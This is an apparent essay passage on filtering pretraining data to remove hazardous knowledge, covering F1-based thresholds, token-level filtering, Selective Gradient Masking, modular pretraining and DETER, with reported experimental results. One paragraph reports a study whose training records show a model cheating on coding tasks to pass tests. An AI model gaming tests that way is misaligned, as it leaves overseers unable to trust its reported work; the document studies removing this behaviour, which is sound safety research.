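F1 is twice the number of target documents flagged, divided by the number of documents flagged plus the number of target documents. Flagging one more document with probability *q* of being target material adds 2*q* to the top of this fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if *q* is more than half the current F1. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) found that when scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. They also found that a classifier with no information gets its best F1 by flagging everything.

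Under the cost rule, a threshold of F1/2 is right only if a miss is (2 − F1)/F1 times as bad as a false positive. That ratio is about 1.2 if the best F1 is 0.9, and 4 if it is 0.4. It depends on the classifier's performance on a particular test set, not on how dangerous the target material is.

A test set with a higher share of target material than the corpus distorts the choice further. Suppose half the test documents are target material and the best F1 is 0.9, which gives a threshold of 45%. If only 1% of the corpus is target material, a corpus document with that score has a 0.8% chance of being target material. Using the threshold on the corpus would make sense only if a miss were as bad as 121 false positives. If the developer had instead maximised F1 on the corpus and reached 0.4, the same classifier's threshold would make sense if a miss were as bad as 4 false positives.

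### Filtering more aggressively

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used the F1-maximising threshold for most of their experiments. To test other thresholds, they first trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens in the data. Among models with the same loss on medical papers, those trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers than those trained with document filtering. Token filtering, the more precise method, could therefore remove as much medical knowledge while doing less damage to knowledge of biology.

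They then compared thresholds in models of several sizes, up to 521 million parameters, using the loss-masking version of token filtering. In large enough models, more aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between predicting medical text poorly and predicting other text well. But it also made models worse at everything else.

Rathi and Radford explain that a low threshold removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large enough model can learn what it needs from what remains. The hypothetical filter from the first section shows how this could work. At its original threshold, it keeps 94,150 of 100,000 documents, including 100 of the 1,000 target documents. Suppose a lower threshold raises its sensitivity from 90% to 99% but cuts its specificity from 95% to 50%. The developer would need to start with 190,000 documents to keep about as many, but only 19 of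 those kept would be target documents. This works only if the extra text exists and covers the subjects that the filter removes most heavily.

Rathi and Radford conclude that even a poor classifier can be an effective filter if the developer lowers the threshold and trains at a large enough scale. However, they tested different thresholds on their best classifier, which still ranked medical tokens well above most others even when a lower threshold made it imprecise. A poor classifier might score some kinds of target material as low as ordinary text, and then no threshold would catch that material without removing nearly everything.

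### Selective Gradient Masking

A filter has to keep or remove each item. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, keeps all the text in the training data but tries to confine what the model learns from target material to a small set of parameters. The developer deletes those parameters after training. The method works as follows:

1. Reserve some parameters for target material. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and hidden units, which process the information at each token. In the first experiment, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in every block.
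2. Sort the training data into three groups: text that a classifier confidently identifies as target material, text that it confidently identifies as harmless, and unlabelled text.
3. When the model trains on target material, calculate the gradient, which specifies how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Set it to zero for every parameter that isn't reserved, so that only the reserved ones learn from the text.
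4. When the model trains on text identified as harmless, switch off the reserved parameters, so that the others learn to work without them.
5. When the model trains on unlabelled text, update all the parameters as usual.
6. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

Target documents that the classifier misses end up in the unlabelled group, where they can change any parameter. The method relies on absorption to limit this. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in target material, a missed document should mostly reinforce what those parameters have learned, which the developer will delete.

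Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target material. They measured how much each story would change the parameters if it were unlabelled. Spanish stories changed the reserved parameters much more than English stories did. But stories in the two languages changed the other parameters by similar amounts, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why those parameters learned so little Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes also matters.

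### Tests with known miss rates

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtering on models with 64 million parameters, leaving the same Spanish stories unlabelled for both methods. They varied the share of Spanish left unlabelled, and at every share above zero, SGTM left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. Its English was also slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training. At the same level of English, SGTM still removed more Spanish than filtering did, so general damage to the model doesn't account for the result.

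To express the benefit as an amount of text, they measured leakage:

1. Train ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, and record each model's loss on Spanish.
2. Find the amount of Spanish that gives an ordinary model the same loss as the SGTM model.
3. Divide that amount by the number of Spanish tokens that SGTM left unlabelled.

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million missed tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, so an ordinary filter would have to catch 99.87% of the Spanish to match SGTM with a classifier that caught 80%.

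For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. These results are encouraging, but even the largest model in the comparison was tiny.

The measurement may also make SGTM look better than it is. Deleting parameters can leave a model assigning extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises its loss even if it still knows some Spanish. The researchers corrected for this in their other tests by adjusting the model's overall tendency to produce each token, but they didn't when they measured leakage.

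If leakage were as low on a real corpus, developers could use much higher thresholds. Suppose one miss is as bad as 94 false positives under ordinary filtering, and damage is proportional to how much target text the model effectively learns from. With 1% leakage, a miss would be about as bad as one false positive, and the best threshold would rise from about 1% to about 50%.

### Varying both kinds of error

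Shilov and colleagues also varied the false positive rate by labelling a chosen share of the English stories as Spanish, and repeated the comparison for many combinations of sensitivity and specificity. Under both methods, false positives reduce what the final model learns from English stories. A filter removes a mislabelled story, while SGTM lets only the reserved parameters learn from it and then deletes those parameters.

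SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at most combinations of the classifier's two error rates, unless the classifier caught all of the Spanish. Its advantage was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80%. It generally left the model worse at English than filtering did, but this disadvantage shrank as the classifier got worse. SGTM is therefore most useful to a developer with a mediocre classifier. With a nearly perfect one, the model would lose more English ability for a smaller gain in removing Spanish.

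A developer could plot a real classifier on this grid, since each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity. But the results apply to random errors. The stories that the simulated classifier missed were like the ones it caught, so the reserved parameters had learned from plenty of similar text. If a real classifier missed every forum post about a dangerous subject, the reserved parameters might not recognise those posts as target material. The simulation also always labelled 10% of the English stories correctly as harmless, an advantage that a real classifier might lack.

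### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The errors in the Wikipedia experiment mentioned earlier came from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to assign each article to one subject and treated the biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, as target material. Articles assigned to other subjects can still contain biology.

They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on neighbouring subjects. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. A 20-fold slowdown is therefore a penalty of 95%. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

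| Subject | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of those steps on other subjects. SGTM removed more biology than the weak filter but also lost much more medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It kept more of these subjects than the strict filter did. The researchers also compared the models throughout training and found that SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, for the same loss on the neighbouring subjects. Repeating the experiment with military articles gave similar results.

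The difference in biology was less durable than the penalties suggest. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture that was half biology, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps to match the unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model, which had similar general knowledge to the SGTM model, took almost as long, at 325 steps. The SGTM model recovered faster than the weakly filtered one at first, so some of the biology was apparently only suppressed. SGTM was still far more durable than a standard method for unlearning knowledge from a finished model, which fine-tuning reversed in 50 steps.

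These models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of weapons knowledge, so the researchers relied on loss. Target material was also much more common than it would be in a real corpus, with Spanish making up about 60% of the tokens in the first experiment. If target material were very rare, the reserved parameters would have fewer examples to specialise on.

### Larger models and realistic errors

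*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives some evidence about rarer material. Its method, a successor to SGTM, adds a separate module to the model for each restricted subject. In one experiment with 800-million-parameter models, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code each made up about 0.25% of the training data. When the researchers removed the labels from half of all the data, deleting a module took away much more knowledge of its subject than filtering did.

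The same project trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, but with complete labels, so those runs didn't test how well training tolerates misses. In a post about *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the researchers list non-random errors as a question for future work and note that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a related method to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding tasks. Half the records showed a model cheating to pass the tests, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of these. When prompted to cheat, the trained model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without the prompt, the method did no better than most alternatives, though it still beat filtering out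 only the labelled examples. The researchers ran each method once and call their evidence for absorption weak. They also chose the labelled examples at random, but point out that realistic labelling errors depend on context.

### Training against the flagged text

Other methods make the classifier's mistakes matter more. *DETER*, for example, both filters out medical text and trains the model against it. *DETER* ranked web pages by medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones until 20% of all tokens were gone. It then used the top quarter of the removed text, 5% of the corpus, as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that increased its loss on this text.

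The training made medical knowledge harder to restore. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers to match the unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed only 3 times as many as with filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

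In this method, a false positive can do damage twice. A harmless page that the filter removes is no longer available for ordinary training, and if it scores high enough, the model also trains against it. The second kind of damage calls for a higher threshold. If training against a harmless page costs *H*, and training against a target page brings a benefit *B*, the cost rule becomes:

train against a page if *q* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

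The researchers used a higher threshold for the negative examples, but like O'Brien and colleagues, they set it by the share of text. Restricting the negative training to individual medical tokens did less damage to biology but made medical knowledge easier to restore.

The method can counteract what the model learns from missed documents only if its effect spreads beyond the negative examples. Some evidence suggests that it does, because the model also got worse at medical papers and exam questions that weren't among those examples. But *DETER* did not vary the classifier's quality, so it is unknown whether the effect would extend to a part of medicine that the classifier consistently missed.
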